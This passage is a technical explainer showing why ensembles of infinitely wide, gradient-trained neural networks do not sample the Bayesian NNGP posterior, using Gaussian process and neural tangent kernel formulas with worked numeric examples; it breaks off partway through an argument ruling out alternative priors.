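# Why ensembles of gradient-trained neural networks do not sample a Bayesian posterior in the infinite-width limit

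## What would it mean for an ensemble to sample a Bayesian posterior?

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks with the same architecture and training set but different random initial weights. Practitioners average the networks' predictions and use the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty, presuming that the networks disagree more where the data constrain the answer less. The older Bayesian approach starts with a probability distribution over the functions that might be true, updates it on the data using Bayes' rule, and takes the spread of the updated distribution as the uncertainty.

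When networks with infinitely wide hidden layers are trained by gradient descent on squared error, the trained networks are not samples from the Bayesian posterior, except in some special cases. Exact formulas exist for this setting, so anyone can check the result. The two recipes are similar enough that they are easy to confuse, and explaining how their results differ requires defining both precisely.

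### Deep ensembles

A neural network computes an output f(x, θ) from an input x and a long list θ of adjustable numbers, its weights. It has hidden layers of simple units between its input and output, and a layer's width is the number of units in it. The weights here include biases, the constants added at each unit. Gradient descent usually starts from a randomly drawn θ and changes it in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error on the training examples fastest.

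Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed using the randomness in neural network training to estimate uncertainty. They draw M independent sets of initial weights (they recommend five), train each network separately on the whole training set with the examples in random order, and treat the M trained networks, the ensemble's members, as an equally weighted mixture. They also tried bagging, in which each member trains on a resampled copy of the data containing only about 63% of the distinct examples, but performance got worse. In their recommended procedure, then, all members train on the same data and differ only in their initial weights and the order of the examples. If every gradient step uses the full training set, as the theory of wide networks usually assumes, the initial weights are the only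 source of difference.

For regression, where the label is a real number, each member in the original method outputs a predicted mean μₘ(x) and a predicted variance σₘ²(x). The ensemble's prediction then has mean and variance

μ̄(x) = (1/M) Σₘ μₘ(x)

σ̄²(x) = (1/M) Σₘ [σₘ²(x) + μₘ(x)²] − μ̄(x)²

The variance is the average of the σₘ²(x), which is the label noise that the members predict, plus the spread of the means μₘ(x) around μ̄(x). The theory drops the first term. It gives each network a single output and trains it on squared error, so only the spread of the predictions remains. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues described this simpler version as a common heuristic and found that it performed worse than the full method on a toy problem of twenty noisy points from a cubic curve. It is still the right version to compare with a Bayesian posterior, because the disagreement between members is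 the part of the variance that might represent uncertainty about the function.

They offered the method as a non-Bayesian alternative that was simpler and less computationally demanding than the Bayesian neural networks of the time. Four years later, *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) still described deep ensembles as lacking "a principled Bayesian justification" and set out to supply one.

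### The Bayesian answer

A Bayesian neural network has the same architecture but treats θ as an unknown quantity with a probability distribution. The prior p(θ) is that distribution before anyone has seen the data. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability of the training data D if θ were the true weights, and in regression it usually expresses the assumption that each label equals f(x, θ) plus Gaussian observation noise of variance σ². Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

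p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(D | θ′) p(θ′) dθ′

To predict the label y at a new input x, one averages the predictions of all possible weights, each in proportion to its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Both integrals have one dimension for each weight in the network, and nobody can compute them exactly for networks of realistic size. But given M independent draws θ₁, …, θ_M from the posterior, the average of p(y | x, θₘ) approximates the second integral, and the approximation improves as M grows. A deep ensemble's prediction is an average of the same form, so whether it approximates the same integral depends on the distribution its θₘ come from.

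Common initialisation schemes draw weights from zero-mean Gaussian distributions, and Bayesian networks commonly use the same Gaussians as a prior, so an untrained ensemble is a set of independent draws from a prior. Training then moves each draw to a function that fits the data. If training turned draws from the prior into draws from the posterior, a deep ensemble would perform exact Bayesian inference in the limit of infinitely many members.

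An ensemble samples a Bayesian posterior if each trained member is an independent draw from that posterior. The members are independent because they train separately. The distribution of a single trained member, over the random choice of its initial weights, must also match the posterior in full, including the covariance between predictions at different inputs. An ensemble with the right average prediction could therefore still fail to sample the posterior.

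It makes sense to apply the test to functions rather than weights, because many settings of θ compute the same function and predictions depend only on the function. Models of different widths also have different weight spaces, so a limit over widths has to be taken in function space, as Grosse (2021) explains in the lecture *Infinite Limits and Overparameterization*.

The prior must be specified before seeing the data, though it need not be the distribution of the untrained networks. Otherwise, one could choose the distribution of the trained networks as the prior. Those networks all fit the training data perfectly, so with noiseless labels Bayes' rule would leave that distribution unchanged, and any method that fits its data perfectly would count as sampling a Bayesian posterior.

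### Gaussian processes

An exact comparison is possible because the ensemble's distribution and the posterior both become Gaussian in wide networks. A Gaussian process (GP) is a distribution over functions whose values f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. It is determined by a mean function, which is zero throughout what follows, and a covariance function or kernel K(x, x′), which is the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). For instance, a kernel that stays large for nearby inputs gives smooth functions, because the values at those inputs are strongly correlated.

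Bayes' rule is easy for a GP. Write X for the training inputs, Y for their labels, and K(X, X) for the matrix of covariances among the training inputs. If the labels are noiseless, conditioning means keeping only those functions that pass through every training point. The functions that survive again form a GP, and Juengermann, Laasri and Merkle (2022), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks*, state its mean and variance, which extend to a covariance between two new inputs x and x′ as follows:

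μ(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y

Σ(x, x′) = K(x, x′) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x′)

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the training labels. A label gets more weight when its input covaries strongly with x, and the inverse matrix corrects for training inputs that carry overlapping information. The posterior covariance is the prior covariance minus the part that the training points account for.

Suppose there is one training point, the prior variance is 1 everywhere, and the covariance between the training input and a new input is 0.8. If the observed label is 2, the posterior at the new input has mean 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A label of −50 would have moved the mean to −40 and left the variance at 0.36. With a fixed kernel and any amount of data, the posterior uncertainty depends on the training inputs but not on their labels, because Y does not appear in the formula for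 Σ. At a training input, the mean equals the label and the variance is zero.

With observation noise of variance σ², the only change to both formulas is that K(X, X)⁻¹ becomes (K(X, X) + σ²I)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

### Why a wide random network is a Gaussian process

Take a network with one hidden layer of N units and a single output,

f(x) = b + Σᵢ wᵢ hᵢ(x),

where hᵢ(x) is the output of hidden unit i, and draw all weights independently from zero-mean Gaussians. Grosse works out the first two moments. The mean of f(x) is zero, because each wᵢ has mean zero and is independent of hᵢ(x). The variance is N σ_w² E[h(x)²] + σ_b², where σ_w² and σ_b² are the variances of the wᵢ and of b. With σ_w² held fixed this grows without bound as the layer widens. The remedy is to set σ_w² = ω/N for some constant ω, and common initialisation schemes scale the weights in this way already.

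Now f(x) is a sum of N small, independent, identically distributed terms plus a Gaussian constant. By the central limit theorem the sum becomes Gaussian as N grows. The multivariate version of the theorem gives the same result for the outputs at any finite set of inputs taken together, which is the definition of a GP. Its kernel is

K(x, x′) = σ_b² + ω E[h(x) h(x′)]

Radford Neal found this limit in the 1990s. As Williams pointed out in *Computing with infinite networks*, Neal proved that the networks converge to a GP as width grows but did not give the covariance function needed to compute with it. Williams derived that function in closed form for certain choices of hidden unit and weight distribution, which made exact predictions with an infinite network possible.

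Deeper networks took another two decades. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, applied the argument one layer at a time. Once a layer is infinitely wide, the inputs to the next layer's units are independent GPs, and the central limit theorem applies again. This gives a recursion for the kernel,

K^l(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(z(x)) φ(z(x′))],

where φ is the nonlinearity in each unit, z is a draw from the GP of the layer before, with kernel K^(l−1), and σ_w² now stands for the weight variance with the factor 1/N taken out. For the popular ReLU nonlinearity, φ(z) = max(0, z), the expectation has a closed form; for others a computer can evaluate the two-dimensional integral numerically.

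Taking the layers to infinite width one after another is a little artificial, since in practice they all grow together. At finite width a layer's inputs are only approximately Gaussian, and the errors might not shrink fast enough to leave later layers unaffected. In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) proved that the Gaussian process limit still holds for fully connected networks of any fixed depth when the hidden layers widen simultaneously, even at different rates. They assume Gaussian weights with the scaling above and a nonlinearity that grows no faster than linearly, a condition that nearly all commonly used nonlinearities meet.

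The kernel K of the output before training is called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. It depends on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variances of the initial weights.

### A definite target

Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that if the prior over functions converges to a GP, the posterior converges to that GP's posterior. The result requires the likelihood to be continuous and bounded, and to depend on the weights only through the network's outputs at the training inputs. Gaussian observation noise with σ² > 0 meets these conditions.

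The reason the result holds is simple. A posterior is a prior reweighted by the likelihood ℓ, so the posterior expectation of any quantity g(f) is a ratio of two prior expectations:

E[g(f) | D] = E[g(f) ℓ(f(X))] / E[ℓ(f(X))]

If g and ℓ are bounded and continuous, convergence of the prior makes the numerator and denominator each converge, so their ratio converges too, provided the denominator does not tend to zero. This argument does not cover noiseless labels, because their likelihood is a delta function, which is not bounded or continuous. The noiseless formulas come from taking the width to infinity first and then letting σ² go to zero in the noisy formulas.

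Hron and colleagues also checked the convergence on a problem small enough for exact sampling. They drew two million random networks from the prior at each of the widths 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and accepted each draw with a probability given by its likelihood. Even at the largest width they accepted only 8,596 draws, about one in 230, so the method is impractical for real problems, but the accepted draws are exact posterior samples. As the width grew, their mean and variance became indistinguishable from those of the GP posterior with kernel K, but stayed clearly different from the curves that the theory of gradient descent predicts for trained networks. Matthews and colleagues had earlier compared finite Bayesian networks with the corresponding GPs on six datasets, using slow but asymptotically exact sampling, and found close agreement on five.

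Exact Bayesian inference in an infinitely wide network therefore gives the NNGP posterior, which follows from the conditioning formulas above with K as the kernel. The predictions of a trained ensemble may or may not follow this distribution.

### The neural tangent kernel

Describing what training does requires a second kernel. Take two inputs x and x′, compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to all its weights at each of them, and form the inner product:

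Θ̂(x, x′) = ⟨∇_θ f(x, θ), ∇_θ f(x′, θ)⟩

This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced. It measures how far a gradient step taken to change the output at x′ also changes the output at x. For the squared-error loss ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² and a small step size η, one step changes the output at any input x by approximately

−η Σᵢ Θ̂(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

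so every training error pulls on the prediction at x with a strength that the kernel sets.

In a network of finite width, the kernel Θ̂ depends on the random initial weights and changes as training updates the weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, Θ̂ converges to a kernel Θ that is the same for every random initialization and stays constant throughout training.

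K and Θ are in general different functions, though the same architecture determines both. K describes how the outputs of untrained networks vary across random initializations, while Θ determines how training changes those outputs.

### Why study infinite width

For a network of ordinary size, we can only approximate the posterior, and the only general way to estimate the distribution of trained networks is to train a great many of them. If the two disagreed, it would be hard to tell whether the difference was real or came from a poor approximation of the posterior.

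Infinite width removes that doubt. With squared error and Gaussian noise, the posterior is the GP above, and Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that the trained networks also follow a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and covariance determined by K, Θ and the training data. We can therefore compare a deep ensemble with the Bayesian posterior by comparing the formulas for their means and covariances, and Lee and colleagues found that the two distributions differ in general. Some researchers argue that networks in this limit are too simple to represent the ones people use, since with a constant Θ the network behaves throughout training like a model linear in its weights. That is a fair objection to applying the result in practice, but the comparison is still exact within the limit.

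## What distribution do infinitely wide trained networks follow?

An untrained, infinitely wide network is a random draw from the GP with kernel K. Training on squared error turns that draw into a function that fits the data, and in the infinite-width limit this function has an exact formula. Applying the formula to every possible draw gives the ensemble distribution, which is the distribution of the fully trained network over random initialisations.

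### How training changes the outputs

Take the loss ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² and let the step size of gradient descent shrink towards zero, so that the weights follow a smooth path. This idealisation is gradient flow. Writing f_t for the network's function at time t, the weights obey

dθ_t/dt = −Σᵢ ∇_θ f_t(xᵢ) (f_t(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

The learning rate only sets the unit of time here, so the equation omits it. By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at a rate equal to its own gradient times the velocity of the weights:

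df_t(x)/dt = ⟨∇_θ f_t(x), dθ_t/dt⟩ = −Θ̂_t(x, X) (f_t(X) − Y)

The inner products of gradients make up the NTK at time t, Θ̂_t. This equation is exact at any width, but it is hard to solve because Θ̂_t depends on weights that change during training.

At infinite width Θ̂_t equals the constant kernel Θ. A wide network has so many weights that each needs to move only a vanishingly small distance for the output to change by a finite amount. The gradients then stay almost where they started, and the network behaves like its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights:

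f_t^lin(x) = f₀(x) + ⟨∇_θ f₀(x), θ_t − θ₀⟩

This linearised network is linear in its weights but usually not in its input x.

### The trained function

With Θ constant, the equation for the training inputs involves only the training errors:

d(f_t(X) − Y)/dt = −Θ(X, X) (f_t(X) − Y)

Its solution is exponential decay,

f_t(X) − Y = e^(−Θ(X, X)t) (f₀(X) − Y)

The matrix exponential multiplies the error component along each eigenvector of Θ(X, X) by e^(−λt), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. If all the eigenvalues are positive, every error goes to zero as t grows, and the network fits the training data perfectly.

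The output at a new input x simply responds to these errors as they decay. Adding up its changes from time zero to infinity requires the integral of e^(−Θ(X, X)t), which is Θ(X, X)⁻¹. The trained function is therefore

f∞(x) = f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (f₀(X) − Y)

The initial function's errors at the training inputs are f₀(X) − Y, and training subtracts from f₀(x) a weighted sum of these errors, with weights that depend on Θ. At the training inputs, the two kernel matrices cancel and leave Y, which confirms that the sign is right. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prints the formula with the last bracket reversed, which would give 2f₀(X) − Y at the training inputs, but the distribution it then states is correct.

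It helps to write A(x) for Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹, a row of weights with one entry per training point. Rearranging the formula then separates the labels from the randomness, as He and colleagues do:

f∞(x) = A(x)Y + [f₀(x) − A(x)f₀(X)]

Every member of the ensemble shares the term A(x)Y, which is the prediction of kernel regression with kernel Θ, a weighted sum of the training labels. The bracket differs between members and does not depend on the labels. Inside it, A(x)f₀(X) is the same regression's prediction of f₀(x) from the initial function's values at the training inputs. The bracket is the error of that prediction, so two members disagree at x by the difference between their errors there.

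Suppose there is one training point x₁ with label 2, and A(x) = 0.7 at some new input x. A member that starts with f₀(x₁) = 1 and f₀(x) = 0.6 has to rise by 1 at x₁, so it rises by 0.7 at x and ends at 1.3. Another member starts at −1 at x₁ and −0.5 at x. It has to rise by 3 at x₁, so it rises by 2.1 at x and ends at 1.6. The shared part of the two outputs at x is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and the random parts are −0.1 and 0.2.

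### The ensemble distribution

The values of f₀ at x and at the training inputs are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance K. The trained function is a fixed linear combination of those values plus a constant, so it is Gaussian too. Its mean and covariance are

μ_E(x) = A(x)Y

Σ_E(x, x′) = K(x, x′) − A(x)K(X, x′) − K(x, X)A(x′)ᵀ + A(x)K(X, X)A(x′)ᵀ

where ᵀ turns a row into a column. Setting x′ = x gives the variance at a single input:

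K(x, x) − 2A(x)K(X, x) + A(x)K(X, X)A(x)ᵀ

K(x, x) is the variance of untrained networks at x. Training subtracts A(x)f₀(X) from f₀(x), and A(x)K(X, x) is the covariance between these two quantities. It appears twice with a minus sign because subtracting a correlated quantity cancels part of the randomness in f₀(x). A(x)K(X, X)A(x)ᵀ is the variance of A(x)f₀(X). This term is positive because the initial values at the training inputs are random too, and correcting them adds some of that randomness to the output at x.

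In the one-point example, suppose the initial variance is 1 everywhere and the covariance between x₁ and x is 0.8, as in the earlier illustration of conditioning. The ensemble's variance at x is then 1 − 2 × 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.7² = 0.37, and its mean is 1.4. Conditioning on the same label gave a variance of 0.36 and a mean of 1.6.

The labels appear in the mean but not in the covariance. At a training input xᵢ, A(xᵢ) has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so the variance is K(xᵢ, xᵢ) − 2K(xᵢ, xᵢ) + K(xᵢ, xᵢ) = 0. All the ensemble members agree there, however noisy the label was. A GP posterior that assumes noiseless labels also has both properties, so we can't use either one to determine whether the ensemble is Bayesian.

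All the spread comes from the initial function, as Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022) point out in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*. If we subtract each member's initial function from its output, every member starts at zero and, at infinite width, ends at exactly A(x)Y, so the members no longer disagree. Much of the theory of wide networks removes the initial function for convenience, which makes its role easy to miss. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), which proves that a sufficiently wide, fully trained ReLU network is equivalent to kernel regression with Θ, writes its final predictor for a network whose initial output is zero. According to *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024), most recent work uses a mirrored architecture and initialisation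 that make the starting output exactly zero. That paper shows that with ordinary initialisation, which is the case that matters for ensembles, training follows kernel regression started from a random draw of the GP.

The formula for Σ_E describes an ensemble with infinitely many members. Zanger and colleagues show that with M members, the sample variance at x follows Σ_E(x, x)/(M − 1) times a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. For the five members that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend, the standard deviation of the sample variance is therefore about 71% of the true variance, so the ensemble gives only a rough estimate of the variance even when the theory holds exactly.

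### When the linearisation holds

The derivation assumed that the kernel stays constant. Lee and colleagues proved how nearly this is true in a wide but finite network. They consider a fully connected network whose hidden layers all have width n, trained on squared error by gradient flow or by gradient descent on the full dataset. The training inputs must be distinct, and the nonlinearity must have a bounded slope that changes without jumps. The smallest eigenvalue λ_min of Θ(X, X) must be positive, and for gradient descent the learning rate must stay below

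η_critical = 2 / (λ_min + λ_max)

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Then for any input x of length at most 1, with probability arbitrarily close to 1 over the initial weights,

sup_t |f_t(x) − f_t^lin(x)| = O(n^(−1/2))

The largest gap between the network and its linearisation during training therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, and so does the change in the kernel. So f_t(x) converges in distribution to the Gaussian that the linearised network predicts.

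The learning rate η must stay below the critical value because gradient descent takes finite steps. One step multiplies an error component with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, so the component grows if ηλ exceeds 2. Keeping η below the critical value prevents this and ensures that the component with the smallest eigenvalue shrinks most slowly. These results assume a parameterisation that draws each weight with variance 1 and multiplies it by a factor proportional to 1/√n inside the network. If the weights are instead drawn with variance proportional to 1/n, as is usual in practice, the same results hold with a learning rate proportional to 1/n.

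The requirement that λ_min be positive is mild. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, 2025) cites a proof that it holds whenever the training inputs are in general position and the nonlinearity is not a polynomial. The smoothness condition is more restrictive because it excludes ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero.

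The proof has to avoid a circular argument. The kernel stays nearly constant only if the weights stay near their starting point, and the weights stay there only if the errors decay quickly, which depends on the kernel. Lee and colleagues consider a small ball around the initial weights within which the gradients hardly change. As long as the weights are inside it, the eigenvalues of Θ̂_t(X, X) stay above λ_min/3, so the errors decay exponentially. This limits the total distance the weights can move, and when n is large, that distance is too short for them to leave the ball.

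Mosig García and colleagues then bounded the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth, bounded nonlinearity. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square gap achievable by pairing draws from one distribution with draws from the other. At any fixed training time t, the squared distance is at most of order log n / n, where n is the width. The bound also has a term that grows like t⁸, which they attribute to rare, badly behaved initialisations. This term becomes negligible at large widths if training time grows no faster than some power of the width, but the bound does not cover unlimited training at a fixed width. Lee and colleagues' bound covers all training times at once, but only with high probability, so it excludes the rare initialisations.

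### Stopping early

The same derivation gives the distribution at any time during training. One replaces A(x) in the mean and covariance with

A_t(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−Θ(X, X)t))

At t = 0, A_t(x) is zero, and the formulas give the untrained ensemble's mean of zero and covariance K. As t grows, A_t(x) approaches A(x).

If training stops early, the ensemble members' predictions still differ at the training inputs, where their covariance is e^(−Θ(X, X)t) K(X, X) e^(−Θ(X, X)t). For a single training point with label 2, Θ(x₁, x₁) = 1 and initial variance 1, the ensemble at t = 1 has mean 1.26 and standard deviation 0.37 at that point. At t = 3, the mean is 1.90 and the standard deviation is 0.05. With more data, the components with large eigenvalues converge first, so an ensemble stopped early is biased towards zero and spread out along the components it has not yet learned. The spread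 still does not depend on the labels, unless they were used to choose the stopping time.

Away from the training inputs, stopping early can either increase or reduce the disagreement. In the example with covariance 0.8, the variance at x is 1 − 1.6A_t(x) + A_t(x)², which is smallest when the weight A_t(x) is 0.8. If the weight ends at 0.7, the variance falls throughout training, to 0.37. If the weight ends at 1.1, the variance falls to 0.36 and then rises to 0.45.

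### The order of the examples

In practice, people train on small random batches, and the members of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' ensembles differ in the order of their training examples as well as in their initial weights. In the kernel regime, with squared error and training that fits every label, the random ordering adds no diversity to the ensemble.

Each step on a batch moves the weights of the linearised network along a combination of the gradients ∇_θ f₀(xᵢ) at the training inputs in that batch. So after any number of steps in any order, the total movement has the form

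θ − θ₀ = Σᵢ cᵢ ∇_θ f₀(xᵢ)

for some coefficients c. *Direction Matters* (2020) notes this restriction for linear regression, where neither full-batch nor stochastic gradient descent can move in a direction outside the span of the data. Fitting the labels then requires Θ(X, X)c = Y − f₀(X), and since Θ(X, X) is invertible, exactly one c satisfies this. Every order that fits the data therefore ends at the same weights, and substituting this c into the linearised network gives the formula for f∞ again.

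Azizan and Hassibi (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*, proved that training on one example at a time reaches a perfect fit for linear models with more weights than data points, if the step size is small enough. The weights converge to the perfect fit closest to their initial values, whether the algorithm cycles through the data or picks examples at random. The result depends on a perfect fit being possible. Otherwise some example always has a nonzero gradient, and with a constant step size the weights never settle. The order of the examples can also matter if training stops before it has converged.

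The results above concern the linearised network. Yang and Littwin (2021) showed in *Tensor Programs IIb* that real networks follow it under stochastic gradient descent too. In the infinite-width limit, a step on a single example changes the output exactly as the constant kernel Θ predicts, and the result extends to larger batches and to all standard architectures, including transformers. The theorem holds the number of steps fixed while the width grows, so it does not by itself cover training to convergence. Finite networks provide some evidence as well. Kobayashi and colleagues compared ensembles trained with full-batch and stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples and found no significant difference.

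### A check with 100 networks

Lee and colleagues tested the time-dependent formula by training 100 networks from different random initialisations on 128 examples, using full-batch gradient descent. Each network had three hidden layers of 8,192 tanh units. They recorded the networks' outputs along the straight line between two training inputs from different classes. Throughout training, the mean of the 100 outputs and a band of two standard deviations around it closely matched the formula.

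Lee and colleagues also plotted the NNGP posterior for the same data. It resembled the distribution of the trained networks but was noticeably different. With 100 members, the sampling error in an estimated standard deviation is only about 7%, so the ensemble was large enough for a fairly fine comparison. The conditions favoured the theory, since the networks were very wide for such a small dataset. They found in other experiments that the linearisation becomes less accurate as the dataset grows and more accurate as the networks get wider.

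## Why is that distribution not a Bayesian posterior?

One restricted form of gradient descent does turn random initial networks into posterior samples. Comparing it with full training shows why an ensemble of fully trained networks does not sample the posterior.

### Training only the last layer

Suppose gradient descent changes only the last layer's weights and leaves every earlier layer at its random initial values. Juengermann and colleagues call such a network weakly trained. Its hidden layers act as a fixed set of random features, and the output is a linear function of the weights that change:

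f(x) = h̄(x) · w, with h̄(x) = [σ_w h(x)/√N, σ_b]

Here h(x) lists the outputs of the N units in the last hidden layer, and the entries of w start as independent standard Gaussian draws. The gradient of f(x) with respect to w is h̄(x), so the NTK for this kind of training is h̄(x) · h̄(x′). Lee and colleagues note that this inner product converges to K(x, x′) as N grows. The initial outputs also have covariance K, so K describes both their randomness and the correction that training makes.

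Write B(x) for K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹. The trained function is

f∞(x) = f₀(x) + B(x)(Y − f₀(X))

Its mean is B(x)Y, which is the NNGP posterior mean. Its covariance is the ensemble covariance with B in place of A:

K(x, x′) − B(x)K(X, x′) − K(x, X)B(x′)ᵀ + B(x)K(X, X)B(x′)ᵀ

All three products equal K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x′), because in the last one K(X, X) cancels one of the two inverses around it. Subtracting this quantity twice and adding it once leaves

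K(x, x′) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x′),

which is the NNGP posterior covariance. Each trained network is therefore an exact draw from the NNGP posterior.

In the one-point example, the correction at x is now 0.8 times the correction at x₁, instead of 0.7 times as under full training. The two members that had ended at 1.3 and 1.6 now end at 1.4 and 1.9. Over all initialisations, the mean is 1.6 and the variance is 0.36, the same as conditioning gave.

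Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes*, explain why correcting a prior draw can amount to conditioning. They call the formula for f∞ Matheron's update rule and trace the idea to geostatistics in the early 1970s. The prediction of f₀(x) from f₀(X) with the smallest mean squared error is B(x)f₀(X). Its error, f₀(x) − B(x)f₀(X), is uncorrelated with f₀(X), and therefore independent of it, because the variables are jointly Gaussian. Learning that f(X) = Y therefore doesn't change the distribution of the error, so we can get a posterior draw by keeping the error from the prior draw and replacing f₀(X) with Y in the prediction.

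Matthews, Hron and colleagues (2017), in *Sample-then-optimize posterior sampling for Bayesian linear models*, connected this rule to gradient descent. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, summarise the result: for a linear model with more weights than data points and noiseless labels, drawing the initial weights from the prior and running gradient descent to convergence is equivalent to sampling the posterior. They credit Osband and colleagues with an extension to observation noise. One adds fresh noise εᵢ of variance σ² to each label and minimises

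Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ − εᵢ)²/σ² + |w − w₀|²,

where w₀ is the initial draw. The penalty keeps the weights from moving further than the noisy labels justify. The correction then uses K(x, X)(K(X, X) + σ²I)⁻¹, and the same cancellation gives the posterior with noise. Sampling also makes Bayesian linear models affordable where the exact computation is too expensive, which is how *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) uses it.

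The equivalence requires training to converge. Lee and colleagues show that before then the last-layer ensemble interpolates between the prior and the posterior, but the intermediate distributions are not posteriors under prior K with Gaussian label noise. In the earlier example, stopping at t = 1 gave the ensemble a mean of 1.26 and a standard deviation of 0.37 at the training point, and training only the last layer gives the same values if K(x₁, x₁) = 1. A posterior with the same mean, conditioned on a noisy label, would have a standard deviation of 0.61, so the ensemble is too narrow.

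It also requires infinite width. At finite width, each ensemble member has its own random features, and training the last-layer weights w samples the posterior of a linear model with those features. Full Bayesian inference would also give more weight to features that explain the labels well, which training w cannot do. In the infinite-width limit, every draw of the features yields the same kernel K, so reweighting the draws would have no effect.

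### What the earlier layers add

When all layers train, the gradient of the output has a part for the last layer's weights and a part for everything before it. The NTK is an inner product of gradients, so it is the sum of the two parts' inner products. The last layer contributes K, as before. Lee and colleagues give the rest as a recursion over layers, starting from Θ¹ = K¹:

Θ^l(x, x′) = K^l(x, x′) + σ_w² E[φ′(z(x)) φ′(z(x′))] Θ^(l−1)(x, x′)

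Here φ′ is the slope of the nonlinearity, and z is a draw from the previous layer's GP. The second term comes from the chain rule, because a change in an earlier layer affects the output only through the slopes of the units above it. This term is a positive definite kernel, which He and colleagues write as Θ − K.

The earlier layers contribute a large share of Θ. For a ReLU network with L hidden layers, σ_w² = 2 and no biases, the recursion gives Θ(x, x) = (L + 1)K(x, x), so the last layer supplies only 1/(L + 1) of the total. The earlier layers also change the kernel's shape. This affects A(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹, whereas a constant rescaling of K would cancel. With one hidden layer and two inputs of equal length at right angles, K(x, x′)/K(x, x) is 1/π, or about 0.32, while Θ(x, x′)/Θ(x, x) is half that. Correcting an error of 1 at one input therefore changes the prediction at the other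 by 0.32 when only the last layer trains and by 0.16 when both layers do.

So the initial function varies according to K, but training corrects it according to Θ. The covariance between f₀(x) − A(x)f₀(X) and the initial values f₀(X) is

K(x, X) − A(x)K(X, X),

and this is zero only if A(x) = B(x). With any other weights, the random part of the trained function is still correlated with the values that training was supposed to replace. Matheron's rule then no longer applies, and the trained network is not a draw from the NNGP posterior.

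An infinitely wide network behaves as a linear model in all its weights, and sample-then-optimise works for linear models, but the network's starting function has the wrong covariance. A Bayesian linear model whose features are the gradients ∇_θ f₀(x), with an independent standard Gaussian prior on its weights, has prior covariance Θ. To sample its posterior, each ensemble member would have to start from a function with covariance Θ, but the linearised network starts from f₀, which has covariance K.

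He et al. describe this as missing variance. They split the linearised network into a last-layer part and an earlier-layer part. The last-layer part begins at f₀, whose covariance K matches the kernel that its gradients generate. The earlier-layer part begins at zero, although its gradients generate the kernel Θ − K. Their remedy is to add an untrainable random function with covariance Θ − K to each ensemble member. This description is fair if the target is the NTK posterior. If the target is the NNGP posterior, the mismatch can equally be attributed to training the earlier layers, and the remedy is to freeze them. Lowering their learning rate to ε times the last layer's rate is not enough, because the training kernel is then K + ε(Θ − K), which differs from K for any ε > 0.

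### Ruling out every other prior

The argument so far does not rule out that the ensemble samples the posterior of a third prior, whose kernel is neither K nor Θ. Lee and colleagues state that gradient descent does not generate samples from "the posterior of any probabilistic model", and Zanger and colleagues note that the ensemble's covariance does not have the canonical form of a GP posterior. The unfamiliar form is weak evidence against such a prior, because the same expression might be a standard posterior covariance under a suitable kernel. The formulas derived so far are enough to settle whether one exists.

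The simplest argument starts with an ensemble that has no training data. Without data, a Bayesian posterior equals its prior, and the ensemble is a GP with kernel K. So if the ensemble is a posterior for every dataset, including the empty one, its prior must be that GP. With a single training point x₁, the posterior mean at x is then y₁K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁), but the ensemble's mean is y₁Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁). In the running example, the posterior mean is 1.6 and the ensemble's mean is 1.4.

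Because ensembles are used only after training, the untrained networks might be just a device for producing samples, and the ensemble's implicit prior might be a different distribution. We can therefore stop requiring a match on the empty dataset and allow any GP prior with a kernel P that is fixed before any data arrive. The ensemble must still match the posterior for every non-empty dataset, and the argument needs only datasets with one point.

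The model can't include observation noise, because the ensemble members agree exactly at a training input. A posterior with noise variance σ² > 0 has variance P(x′, x′)σ²/(P(x′, x′) + σ²) there, which is zero only if P(x′, x′) = 0, and then the label could not affect the function at all.

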